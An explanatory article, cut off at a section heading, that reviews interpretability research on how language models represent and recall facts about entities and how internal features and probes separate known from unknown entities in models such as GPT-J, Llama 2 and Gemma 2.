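# How Language Models Distinguish Entities They Know from Entities They Do Not

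## How a language model represents a name

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. During training it absorbs information about particular people, places, works and organizations, which researchers call entities. It absorbs more about some entities than others, since training text may mention a famous basketball player in many documents and a provincial chess champion in one or two. The model can still write an equally fluent sentence after either name. Some of those sentences are false, and false statements about entities the model has barely encountered are an important part of what people call hallucinations.

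Work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, suggests that a model builds a representation rich in facts for a famous name and a much thinner one for an obscure or invented name. An obscure name belongs to a real entity that probably appeared rarely or never in training, while an invented name is a plausible one that the experimenters made up. Harry Potter does not count as an invented name because the character, though fictional, appears often in training text.

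Researchers have also found internal quantities that separate entities a model recognizes from entities it does not, regardless of what the model can say about them. This familiarity signal influences whether the model retrieves facts, guesses or declines to answer. Google's Gemma 2 models, for example, contain features that mark an entity as known or unknown, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline by default and to answer when it recognizes the name. Understanding these findings requires knowing how a model processes a name in the ordinary case, when it correctly recalls a fact about the entity.

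### From prompt to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, illustrate this case with the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which both models they studied, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete with "Apple". The subject, meaning the entity the fact is about, is Beats Music, an online streaming service. The words "is owned by" express the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute, a fact about the subject.

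The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Unusual names tend to be split into several tokens. The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". None of these fragments identifies an athlete, so the network has to combine them. Each position in a model of this kind receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the whole name is first available at its final token, "nea", which is called the last subject token.

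Each token then receives a vector, a long list of numbers, from a lookup table that training has filled in. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2, 28 in GPT-J), and every layer adds two things to the vector at each position:

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention sublayer, and m(ℓ) is the output of its MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network). Roughly, each layer reads x and adds its attention and MLP outputs to it. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, researchers can split it into the contributions of single components, delete one or insert their own, and see how the answer changes.

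Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one position to another. Each attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head scores that position and each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to add a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. The MLP sublayer works on each position separately. Many researchers treat it as a kind of memory in which the first set of weights detects patterns in the incoming vector, and each detected pattern adds a stored vector from the second set to the stream. Geva and colleagues inspected the stored vectors that contribute most at the last token of a subject in GPT-2. For Beats Music, one of these vectors, in layer 20, favored the tokens "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud".

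After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position (here the word "by") into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an intermediate layer, which gives a rough readout of the tokens that vector makes most likely.

In the example, the word "owned" matters to the prediction only in the first few layers, after which the final position seems to have absorbed its information. The subject tokens keep mattering until much deeper in the network. Geva and colleagues found this pattern by measuring how sensitive the answer is to each position at each layer, and it also held on average across all their prompts.

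### The three-step account of fact recall

From these and other experiments, they proposed a three-step account in which the model enriches the representation of the subject, transfers the relation, and then extracts the attribute. This account remains the usual starting point, and Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) call it influential in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. The models tested, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), are old and small by current standards. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements. For each model, the researchers kept only the prompts it completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

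Early layers enrich the vector at the last subject token by adding attributes of the subject. Geva and colleagues devised the attributes rate to measure this enrichment. They applied the logit lens to the vector, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and calculated the share that appeared on a list of words associated with the subject. The list came from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, with common words and very short fragments removed, and averaged more than 1,000 tokens per subject. The rate at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. For Joe Montana, the American football player, the high-scoring tokens for GPT-J's vector included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football".

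Little of this comes from the lookup table. Even the best single token of a name reached an attributes rate of only 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, averaged over subjects. The MLP sublayers contribute most of it. Deleting the output of ten consecutive early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 lowered the rate by about 88%, while doing the same to attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%.

The attributes rate counts any uncommon word that appears near the subject on Wikipedia, even if it isn't true of the subject, so a high rate does not mean the vector is full of true facts. GPT-2's vector for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, favored "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens is an approximation and is less accurate in early layers. Invented names have no Wikipedia paragraphs, so comparing them with famous names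 requires a different measure.

Meanwhile, information about the relation travels to the final position. The researchers showed this with a method they named attention knockout. They set a head's score for a chosen position to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weight zero, so the final position receives nothing directly from the chosen one. They did this over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at one layer could still get through at a neighboring one. Blocking the relation tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35% to 45%, mainly when the blocked layers were early ones. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle-to-upper layers lowered it by up to 60%.

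Part of the 60% fall occurs because GPT-family models depend on whatever token comes first in the prompt, and in "Beats Music is owned by" the subject comes first. When the researchers left the first position accessible, the largest fall was about 40%. Information about the relation still arrived before information about the subject.

Attribute extraction is the last step. Attention heads in the upper layers copy the requested attribute from the subject to the final position, where the model produces the answer. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction event whenever the top token of an attention sublayer's contribution to the final position matched the model's eventual answer. At least one such event occurred in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts and 76.7% of the GPT-J prompts. Blocking the subject tokens reduced the GPT-2 figure to 30.2%. Extraction moved the correct attribute to the top from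 an average rank of about 1,000th among all tokens in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent word.

To test whether extraction needs an enriched subject, the researchers patched early versions of the subject's vectors into the later attention sublayers, as though enrichment had stopped after a few layers. The extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Patching the other positions reduced it less, which suggests that the relation words are ready for use very early while the subject needs more processing. Attention heads also store some knowledge. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2, a head's weights linked one of the name's tokens to the answer.

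### The account on newer models

The general account has held for later and larger models, but several of its details have not. Mamba models, which are not transformers, show the same dependence on the subject. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports that blocking information from the subject tokens to the last token in the later-middle layers consistently reduces the probability of the correct answer.

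Where facts enter the subject's vector seems to vary between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, using 100 correctly completed prompts for each. They changed the attributes rate to also count words close in meaning to the listed ones, since larger models often express the same fact in different words. Knocking out early MLP sublayers greatly reduced the rate in GPT-2 and the smallest Llama model, as the 2023 account would predict. In most Qwen models, knocking out early attention sublayers also caused a large drop. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 behaved more like Qwen, so the split does not strictly follow model families. Choe and colleagues state that they do not know the cause.

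A fact also does not appear to be located in a single layer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze an entity's vectors after a given layer and tested whether the model still gave the right answer. Over 2,000 prompts per model, the earliest layer at which it did was on average 4.61 in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B (36 layers). They then searched for the smallest set of layers sufficient for a right answer. Several layers were normally necessary, but others could be skipped, and for about four facts in five a second, deeper set also worked. They caution that they cannot tell whether a model uses these deeper sets in an ordinary run or only when an intervention forces it to.

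The subject's vector also depends on the words before the name. Niwa and colleagues used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", in which the correct club changes with the year. When they copied the vector at the last subject token from a run with one year into a run with another, the prediction shifted toward the first year's club in all four models they tested. By contrast, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intrusion Pathway* that a preceding sentence on an unrelated topic left the subject's measured enrichment effectively unchanged, even though the correct answer lost support. They also found that deleting everything the MLP sublayers write at the subject lowers the correct answer's score, but they decline to attribute all of that loss to the associations that enrichment measures detect.

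The account of extraction as a lookup directed by the relation has needed the largest correction. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined mainly Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and found that it produces the answer by adding up separate contributions. Some heads attend to the subject and extract its attributes whatever the question, so they promote "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks for his country. Other heads attend to the relation and promote a range of fitting answers, such as the names of many countries, largely independently of the subject. The correct answer scores highest because both kinds of head promote it. When a name is unfamiliar and the subject's vector contributes nothing, the relation heads would presumably still promote plausible countries. Chughtai and colleagues did not test that case, and their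 preliminary results suggest that these heads are less independent of the subject in larger models.

All of this evidence comes from prompts that the models answered correctly. Niwa and colleagues, who filtered their prompts in the same way as Geva and colleagues, describe this as standard practice. The filter is reasonable for studying recall, because a wrong answer offers no recalled fact to trace. But it meant that the three-step account could not show what happens for an unknown name. Enrichment might fail, the heads might extract something else, or another part of the network might detect that the name is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, identified this as a significant gap. They also found a similar recall circuit in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, where early heads merge the parts of a name into its last token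 and later heads carry attributes from there to the final position. Unlike the 2023 study, theirs compared prompts about known and unknown entities.

### Tools for reading and changing the vector

Much of this later work relies on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector (the vector at some position and layer) as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

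x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

Each d is a fixed direction in the dictionary, each f is how strongly that direction is active for x, and b is a constant. The dictionary has more entries than x has dimensions, but nearly all the f values are zero for any given x. Training produces this sparsity by minimizing the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the number of nonzero f values, so a larger λ gives a simpler but less exact description. A direction with an interpretable meaning is called a feature, or in many papers a latent. The meaning is a person's interpretation of the texts that activate the feature. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a well-known feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across different descriptions, languages and even images.

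A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum with a cutoff, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label they already have, such as "known" or "unknown". Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work that used probes at an entity's last token to estimate how much a model has stored about it, without generating any text. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Choe and colleagues note that this limitation led researchers to turn to interventions.

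Researchers often grade a probe or feature by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. Computing it doesn't require choosing a cutoff score. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B that separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which means it puts a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer in the right order about 73% of the time.

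Steering turns reading into intervention. The researcher adds a chosen direction d to the residual stream while the model runs, with a coefficient α that sets the strength:

x → x + αd

If the model's behavior changes in the expected way, the direction has a causal effect, which a probe alone cannot establish. When Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge. A push that large takes the vector well outside its normal range, so the result shows what the direction can do but not how much it does in ordinary use. Careful studies also steer with random directions of the same strength to check whether any large disturbance would have the same effect.

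A base model has been pretrained on text and continues whatever text it receives. A chat model is a base model trained further to act as an assistant. During this further training, developers encourage knowledge refusal, which means declining to answer for lack of information rather than because a request is harmful. Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which Ferrando and colleagues quote, states that training examples of this kind improved factuality. Experiments on refusals therefore normally need the chat model, though an experiment on a base model can show whether a familiarity signal exists.

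### Recognition, stored attributes and the answer

Researchers can use these tools to measure whether the model recognizes a name, how many attributes the vector at the name's last token holds, and whether the eventual answer is right, wrong or withheld. The everyday word "know" doesn't distinguish between these. The measures often agree, since a famous name tends to score well on all of them, but they don't have to.

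A language model can draw heavily on the subject of a question and still answer wrongly, although earlier work had proposed a strong contribution from the subject as a sign of factuality. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compares how much information flows from the subject tokens to the last token in LLaMA-3-8B when the model answers correctly and when it does not. In one group of wrong answers, the flow in the middle layers is as large as in correct answers. In another group, it is consistently smaller, which suggests that the model answered without drawing much on the subject.

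A model can also answer correctly while knowing almost nothing about the entity. Geva and colleagues found attention heads that extract attributes for many different prompts, including one that links the name fragment "oglu" to "Turkish" and "Sven" to "Swedish". A model could therefore give an invented person a plausible nationality based on the name alone, and a lucky guess about an obscure real person would look exactly like recall.

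Recognition is harder to define. A name might appear often in training text, for instance in bylines or lists of credits, with almost no information about the person. A model could then plausibly have a strong familiarity signal for the name but almost no stored attributes. Conversely, a chat model may decline to answer a question that its base version would answer correctly, because the training that taught it to decline has made it too cautious.

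These possibilities affect how to interpret the labels "known entity" and "unknown entity". Each experiment assigns them using its own test, commonly whether the model answers questions about the entity correctly. A label based on that test records whether the answers were correct. The experiment still has to show whether the label also tracks recognition or the number of attributes in the vector.

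## How enrichment differs between known and unknown subjects

Two studies from 2024 extended this work to prompts and entities that models handle badly. One compared prompts that a model answered correctly with prompts it answered incorrectly, and measured how much the MLP sublayers contributed to the correct answer at the subject's position. The other trained a probe to predict, from an entity's vector alone, how well a model would answer questions about that entity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither study sorted entities into known and unknown.

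### Enrichment failure and extraction failure

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) took the prompts for *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* from ParaRel, an existing set of fill-in-the-blank facts such as "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is" (Dutch). They kept only relations with one possible answer per subject, which left about 80,000 prompts. They tested an instruction-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Pythia with 6.9 billion, and GPT-J, which Geva and colleagues had also studied. They took each model's most likely capitalized token as its answer to a prompt, and counted it as correct if the true answer began with that token.

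Their measure applies the logit lens to the output of the MLP sublayers at the last subject token:

I(ℓ) = e · LayerNorm(m(ℓ))

Here m(ℓ) is again the MLP output, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before producing output, and e is the vector that the model uses to score the true answer's token. A higher I(ℓ) means that the sublayer favors the true answer more strongly. Yu and colleagues ranked the answer against the whole vocabulary at every layer and kept its best rank. They treated the answer as present if that rank was in the top 1% (320 or better in Llama 2, and 502 or better in the other two models).

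This cutoff divides the errors into two types. In an enrichment failure, the true answer never reaches the top 1%, so the MLP sublayers have added little information about it to the subject's representation. In an extraction failure, the answer reaches the top 1%, but the attention heads in later layers do not select it from among the subject's attributes. The answer reached the top 1% for the vast majority of prompts that the models completed correctly.

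| Model | Prompts answered correctly | Enrichment failures, share of errors | Extraction failures, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

By this test, Llama 2 and Pythia made most of their errors on prompts where the subject's representation already contained the answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has many more enrichment failures because it lacks general world knowledge. But GPT-J answered slightly more of its prompts correctly than Pythia did, so this cannot easily explain why its share of these failures is more than twice as large. The logit lens may work less well on GPT-J's MLP outputs.

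The averages for each layer show the same division. The early and middle MLP sublayers contribute a lot of information about the true answer when the model answers correctly and in extraction failures, but much less in enrichment failures. In both types of error, the upper attention sublayers poorly separate the true answer from competing attributes. Yu and colleagues conclude that extraction depends on enrichment, because the attention heads cannot select an answer that the earlier layers have not supplied.

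Their examples illustrate the two types of failure. Llama 2 completed "Asprey's headquarters are in" with "New", though the luxury goods company is based in London. They classify this as an enrichment failure. For Darrell Nulisch, an American blues singer from Dallas, the model gave Chicago, which they classify as an extraction failure. Another of their extraction failures comes from an error in the dataset. The model correctly answered that Vladimir Nabokov was born in Russia, but ParaRel lists Germany. Six examples cannot show how often this happens, but dataset errors like this one would inflate the share of extraction failures, because a model tends to know a good deal about the people involved.

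Yu and colleagues also tested the division between enrichment and extraction failures by adding random noise to the subject's input vectors. They kept the noise samples that moved the model toward the true answer, then swapped individual MLP and attention outputs between the noisy and ordinary runs. The outputs with the largest effect came mostly from lower MLP sublayers at the subject in enrichment failures, and from upper attention sublayers just before the answer in extraction failures. This supports the division, although the noise usually did not make the model favor the true answer. The retained samples lowered the average log ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the true answer's from 11.7 to 2.3. If these are natural logarithms, the wrong answer was still about ten times as likely as the true one.

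Enrichment and extraction failures also differ on measures that do not depend on the logit lens. In enrichment failures, the subject's input vector had a weaker association, measured as an inner product, with both the true answer (0.47 against 1.17) and the wrong answer the model gave (0.81 against 1.69). The wrong answers were also harder to change with noise. In enrichment failures, 86% of noise samples failed to make the model prefer the true answer, compared with 45% in extraction failures. Yu and colleagues write that the models were less certain in enrichment failures, but the entropies they report are slightly lower for those failures (4.54 against 4.76), which indicates more certainty.

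### How firm the division is

The top-1% cutoff is lenient because the answer needs to reach it in only one layer. If 32 layers ranked tokens randomly and independently, a given token would reach the top 1% at least once about 28% of the time. Real layers are neither random nor independent, so this is only a rough guide. Without a comparison against wrong answers of the same kind, it is unclear how many extraction failures are chance hits. Some hits may also come from name fragments that hint at the answer.

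The logit lens works poorly in early layers, which adds to the uncertainty. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that it mostly returns rare tokens there, and Yu and colleagues suggest that future work use the tuned lens, a version with a trained correction for each layer. Yu and colleagues' measure also covers only MLP outputs at the subject. In most Qwen models, early attention also enriches the subject, so the measure might count facts as enrichment failures even though they are present in the subject's vector.

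Kukreja and colleagues include a comparison that the 2024 test lacked. They measure how strongly the MLP sublayers favor the subject's own attributes and subtract how strongly they favor other entities' attributes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was positive and, excluding the final layer, peaked at layer 30 of 32. With attribute words from Wikipedia, the difference was 0.231 (95% interval 0.178 to 0.285). The MLP sublayers therefore write information specific to the entity, though some of it appears well after the early layers described in the three-step account.

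*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* uses a different test to divide errors on 12,293 prompts made from Wikidata facts. It blocks attention from the subject tokens and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. It classes a wrong answer as associated with the subject if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. By this test, 84% of the errors in LLaMA-3-8B and 86% of those in Mistral 7B were unassociated.

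These figures are very different from the 22% of enrichment failures in Llama 2, but the two tests measure different things. Yu and colleagues looked for the true answer in the subject's representation, while the later study measured how much the model's actual answer depended on the subject. A model can give a wrong answer that barely depends on the subject even though the subject's vector contains the right one. The later test is also strict because its threshold is an average over correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it.

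The later study confirms that some errors involve a weaker subject representation. In LLaMA-3-8B, the subject vectors in associated errors were about as long as those in correct answers, but in unassociated errors they were shorter in nearly all layers, at about 95% of that length in layers 10 to 15. The output probabilities were also more spread out in unassociated errors, as Yu and colleagues expected for enrichment failures. However, a 5% difference in average length is too small to identify an unknown subject by itself.

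### Predicting accuracy from the entity's vector

If a subject's vector contains less information when the model knows less, a probe should be able to estimate how much the model knows about an entity before the model answers any question. Gottesman and Geva (2024) tested this in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* with a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities).

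They gave the model the prompt "This document describes" followed by the entity's name, which kept the name out of the first position. They then took the vectors at the last subject token from three consecutive layers, centered about three quarters of the way through the network. They rescaled every entry of these vectors to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged the three into a single vector z. The probe computes

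f(z) = σ(θ · z)

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The training target was the model's average accuracy on questions about the entity, and the training procedure minimized the squared difference between prediction and target.

Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 entities from PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities of varying popularity. Each entity had 5.3 questions on average, about attributes such as birthplace, occupation, genre and director. They counted a question as answered correctly if the response to at least one wording of it contained an accepted form of the answer. They trained the probe on 65% of the entities, tuned it on 15% and tested it on the remaining 20%.

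The KEEN paper reports the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. It compares KEEN with similar probes trained only on the output of the last attention sublayer or the last MLP sublayer, and with the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page.

| Model | KEEN | Last attention output | Last MLP output | Wikipedia views |
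|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

KEEN beat every baseline in every model, by a wide margin over page views but by only 0.04 to 0.08 over the attention baseline. Its correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 means that the probe accounts for between a third and a little under half of the variation in accuracy between entities. Its predictions were too high for the entities the model knew least about and too low for those it knew best.

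The probe also works beyond short questions. Gottesman and Geva trained a version to predict the share of correct claims in biographies written by the model, and its predictions correlated with the actual share at 0.66 to 0.77. Probes trained on question accuracy still reached 0.60 to 0.62 on the biographies without retraining. The vector therefore carries information about how reliable the model is on an entity across tasks.

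This information may be partly about the kind of entity. Gottesman and Geva also trained a version of KEEN on the logit lens readout of the vector. It performed about equally well and shows which tokens influence the prediction. Tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy, while numbers, abbreviations and word endings tended to lower it. They interpret the first group as areas the models know well and the second as gaps in the models' knowledge.

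Some kinds of entity may also attract easier questions. Pythia 12B scored 0.67 on both George Washington and Amin Amidu Sulemana, a Ghanaian politician whose vector strongly favored "Senator", though it very likely knows less about Sulemana. A model that identifies someone as a Ghanaian politician can answer questions about his occupation and citizenship without knowing anything else about him, and the probe's target treats these answers the same as recalled biography.

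### What changes after fine-tuning

A probe can pick up anything that accompanies knowledge, so Gottesman and Geva also tested whether changing a model's knowledge changed the score. For each of 20 entities, they separately fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about that entity, adjusting less than 0.5% of the model's parameters, and scored the resulting model with the original probe. On average, accuracy on the target entity rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18.

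This is better evidence than the correlations because the score rose when the researchers added knowledge. But the paragraphs also repeated the entity's name, and training went through them 100 times, so the name must have become more familiar along with the facts. The experiment cannot separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of knowledge. Fine-tuning on text that repeats a name without describing the entity would help separate them.

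The models' accuracy on 256 other entities fell after fine-tuning, while the KEEN scores for those entities stayed about the same. Gottesman and Geva suspected that the vectors still contained the facts but that the model no longer produced them. To test this, they selected 85 entities whose accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while their average score had gone from 0.46 to 0.49. They then took the subject's vectors from an intermediate layer of the fine-tuned model and inserted them into its second-to-last layer, skipping the layers in between. Accuracy rose by 0.24 on average, nearly to its original level.

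The later layers had therefore suppressed information that was still in the subject's vector. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a base model answered correctly but its fine-tuned version got wrong on an exact-match test. In 77.3% of cases, the problem was the format or length of the response, and a prompt with four examples recovered 90% of the answers. In both studies, a wrong answer after fine-tuning was weak evidence that the model had lost the fact.

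The probe is similarly poor at detecting errors on subjects that the model knows. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* includes a probe trained on the same kind of subject vectors to separate correct from wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.91 in LLaMA-3-8B and 0.81 in Mistral 7B when the wrong answers were unassociated with the subject, but only 0.65 and 0.57 when they were associated with it. The subject's vector helps to show whether the model has information about the subject, but gives little indication of whether the model will use the right information.

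### What weak enrichment leaves open

An enrichment failure supports few conclusions about what a model knows. In the Asprey prompt, the word "London" never reached the top 1% at the company's name. Llama 2 may know Asprey well as a jewelry seller and lack only the location of its headquarters. It may recognize the name from advertisements but have almost no facts about the company. Or it may not recognize the name at all and be guessing from parts of it.

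The measure used by Yu and colleagues gives the same result in all three cases because it scores only the token for the true answer. Even if "jewelry" and "diamonds" ranked at the top of the subject's vector, the error would still count as an enrichment failure. The KEEN score covers questions about a subject as a whole, and Gottesman and Geva acknowledge that their probe cannot identify individual facts. A score of 0.3 for Asprey would predict that the model answers about three in ten questions about the company correctly, but not whether the question about its location is one of them. A company about which the model knows a few facts could also get the same score as an unrecognized name whose questions are easy to guess.

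Using both measures would only partly help. If the KEEN score were high but "London" were missing, that would suggest a gap in otherwise good knowledge. With a low score, a missing "London" could still mean either that the model does not recognize the name or that it recognizes the name but knows little about it.

The fact might also be stored in the model without reaching the subject's vector. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, given the original text leading up to it, could either continue the text with the fact or give it as the answer to a question. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four short questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could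 not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one.

In small models, then, weak enrichment will often mean that the model lacks the fact, while in large ones it may often mean that the prompt failed to retrieve a fact the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues tested only the models' answers, so their results do not show whether retrieval fails at the subject or later.

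*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tries to measure recognition of an entity separately from knowledge of any particular fact. It notes that a model which recognizes an entity through one fact scores zero if the only question is about another. It therefore asks one open-ended question about each entity and gives credit for any specific correct fact. This separates a missing fact from general ignorance of the entity, but a model that recognizes the name and can recall nothing specific would still score zero. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) finds linear directions in the activations that separate facts a model is about to recall correctly from those it is about to get wrong. These directions could reveal a gap in the model's knowledge of a familiar entity, which a single score for the whole entity cannot do.

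Checking the training data could settle some of these cases. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a set of models and their pretraining text, with every entity mention marked, so researchers can see whether a name appeared in the text and what was said about it. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Gottesman and Geva had such a record for their entities. Both studies also used only real entities, with no invented names for comparison, so they could not show what a subject's vector looks like when the name was certainly absent from the training data.

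## Features in Gemma 2 that mark an entity as known or unknown

KEEN produces a score for each entity. Ferrando and colleagues instead looked for a single feature in the subject's vector that is active for entities the model knows, or for entities it does not know, regardless of the entity's type. They searched Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models.

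### Entities and labels

They collected about 35,000 entities of four types from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts, along with several attributes of each.

| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Movies | 10,895 | director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | country, population, elevation, coordinates |
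| Songs | 8,448 | artist, album, publication year, genre |

Ferrando and colleagues used a template to turn each attribute into an unfinished statement, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", for the base model to complete. They checked the completions with fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling. They labeled an entity known if the model completed at least two of its attributes correctly and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. The labels are specific to each model, so a city labeled known for Gemma 2 9B may be labeled unknown for Gemma 2 2B.

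Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that this rule mislabels some entities, either because the model guesses well or because the test misses something the model knows. Lucky guesses probably cause more errors for entity types with more attributes, because each attribute gives the model another chance. If a model guessed each attribute of an unfamiliar entity correctly 20% of the time, about 10% of unfamiliar players, which have three attributes, would pass as known, compared with about 34% of unfamiliar movies, which have six.

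Random labeling errors make known and unknown entities harder to separate, so they cannot explain why a feature separates them well. But lucky guesses are not entirely random, because some rely on hints in the name, and a feature that responds to such names could appear to separate the groups slightly better than it does.

An entity labeled known may also be only partly known. Ferrando and colleagues' rule counts a movie as known whether the model answers two of six questions about it correctly or all six. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* uses a similar dataset, with football players instead of basketball players. Gemma 2 2B recalled at least one attribute and missed at least one for 1,865 of the dataset's 3,669 entities.

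### Scoring the features

For each prompt, Ferrando and colleagues took the residual stream at the last subject token in every layer and passed it through that layer's sparse autoencoder. In Gemma Scope's design, each feature has a learned threshold. If its raw score is below the threshold, the activation is exactly zero, so a feature is either active or inactive on a given name. For feature j in layer ℓ, they calculated how often it is active in each group:

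f_known(ℓ, j) = (known-entity prompts on which the feature is active) / (all known-entity prompts)

f_unknown(ℓ, j) = (unknown-entity prompts on which the feature is active) / (all unknown-entity prompts)

The separation score is the difference between the two shares:

s_known(ℓ, j) = f_known(ℓ, j) − f_unknown(ℓ, j)

s_unknown(ℓ, j) = f_unknown(ℓ, j) − f_known(ℓ, j)

A feature's s_known is 1 if it is active on every known entity and on no unknown one, and 0 if it is active equally often in both groups.

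Ferrando and colleagues wanted a feature that works for every type of entity, so they calculated the score separately for players, movies, cities and songs, and judged each feature by its lowest score:

m(ℓ, j) = min over types t of s(ℓ, j, t)

The search selects the feature with the largest m(ℓ, j) across all layers and features. One run uses s_known to find a known-entity feature, and another uses s_unknown to find an unknown-entity feature.

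The invented numbers below show why the minimum matters. Each cell gives the shares of known and unknown entities that activate a feature, followed by the resulting s_known.

| | Players | Movies | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 98% − 3% = 0.95 | 88% − 8% = 0.80 | 85% − 10% = 0.75 | 40% − 30% = 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Feature B | 80% − 10% = 0.70 | 78% − 12% = 0.66 | 74% − 12% = 0.62 | 70% − 12% = 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

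Feature A separates known players from unknown ones almost perfectly and has the higher average score, but it barely separates known songs from unknown ones. It might represent something like celebrity, which would be little help with a song title. Feature B ranks higher because its lowest score is 0.58, compared with 0.10 for feature A.

A feature could also score well because it responds to something common in all text. For example, a feature for rare words would probably be active on many unfamiliar names, but also on many other words. Ferrando and colleagues therefore excluded every feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

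The minimum rule favors general features, so the search would miss separate features for recognizing players and songs. The search also covers more than 400,000 candidates, since Gemma Scope's smaller dictionaries have about 16,000 features per layer and Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. The best of so many is likely to score somewhat better on the entities used to choose it than on new ones. Ferrando and colleagues used half of the entities for the search and kept 10% for validation and 40% for testing.

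### What the search found

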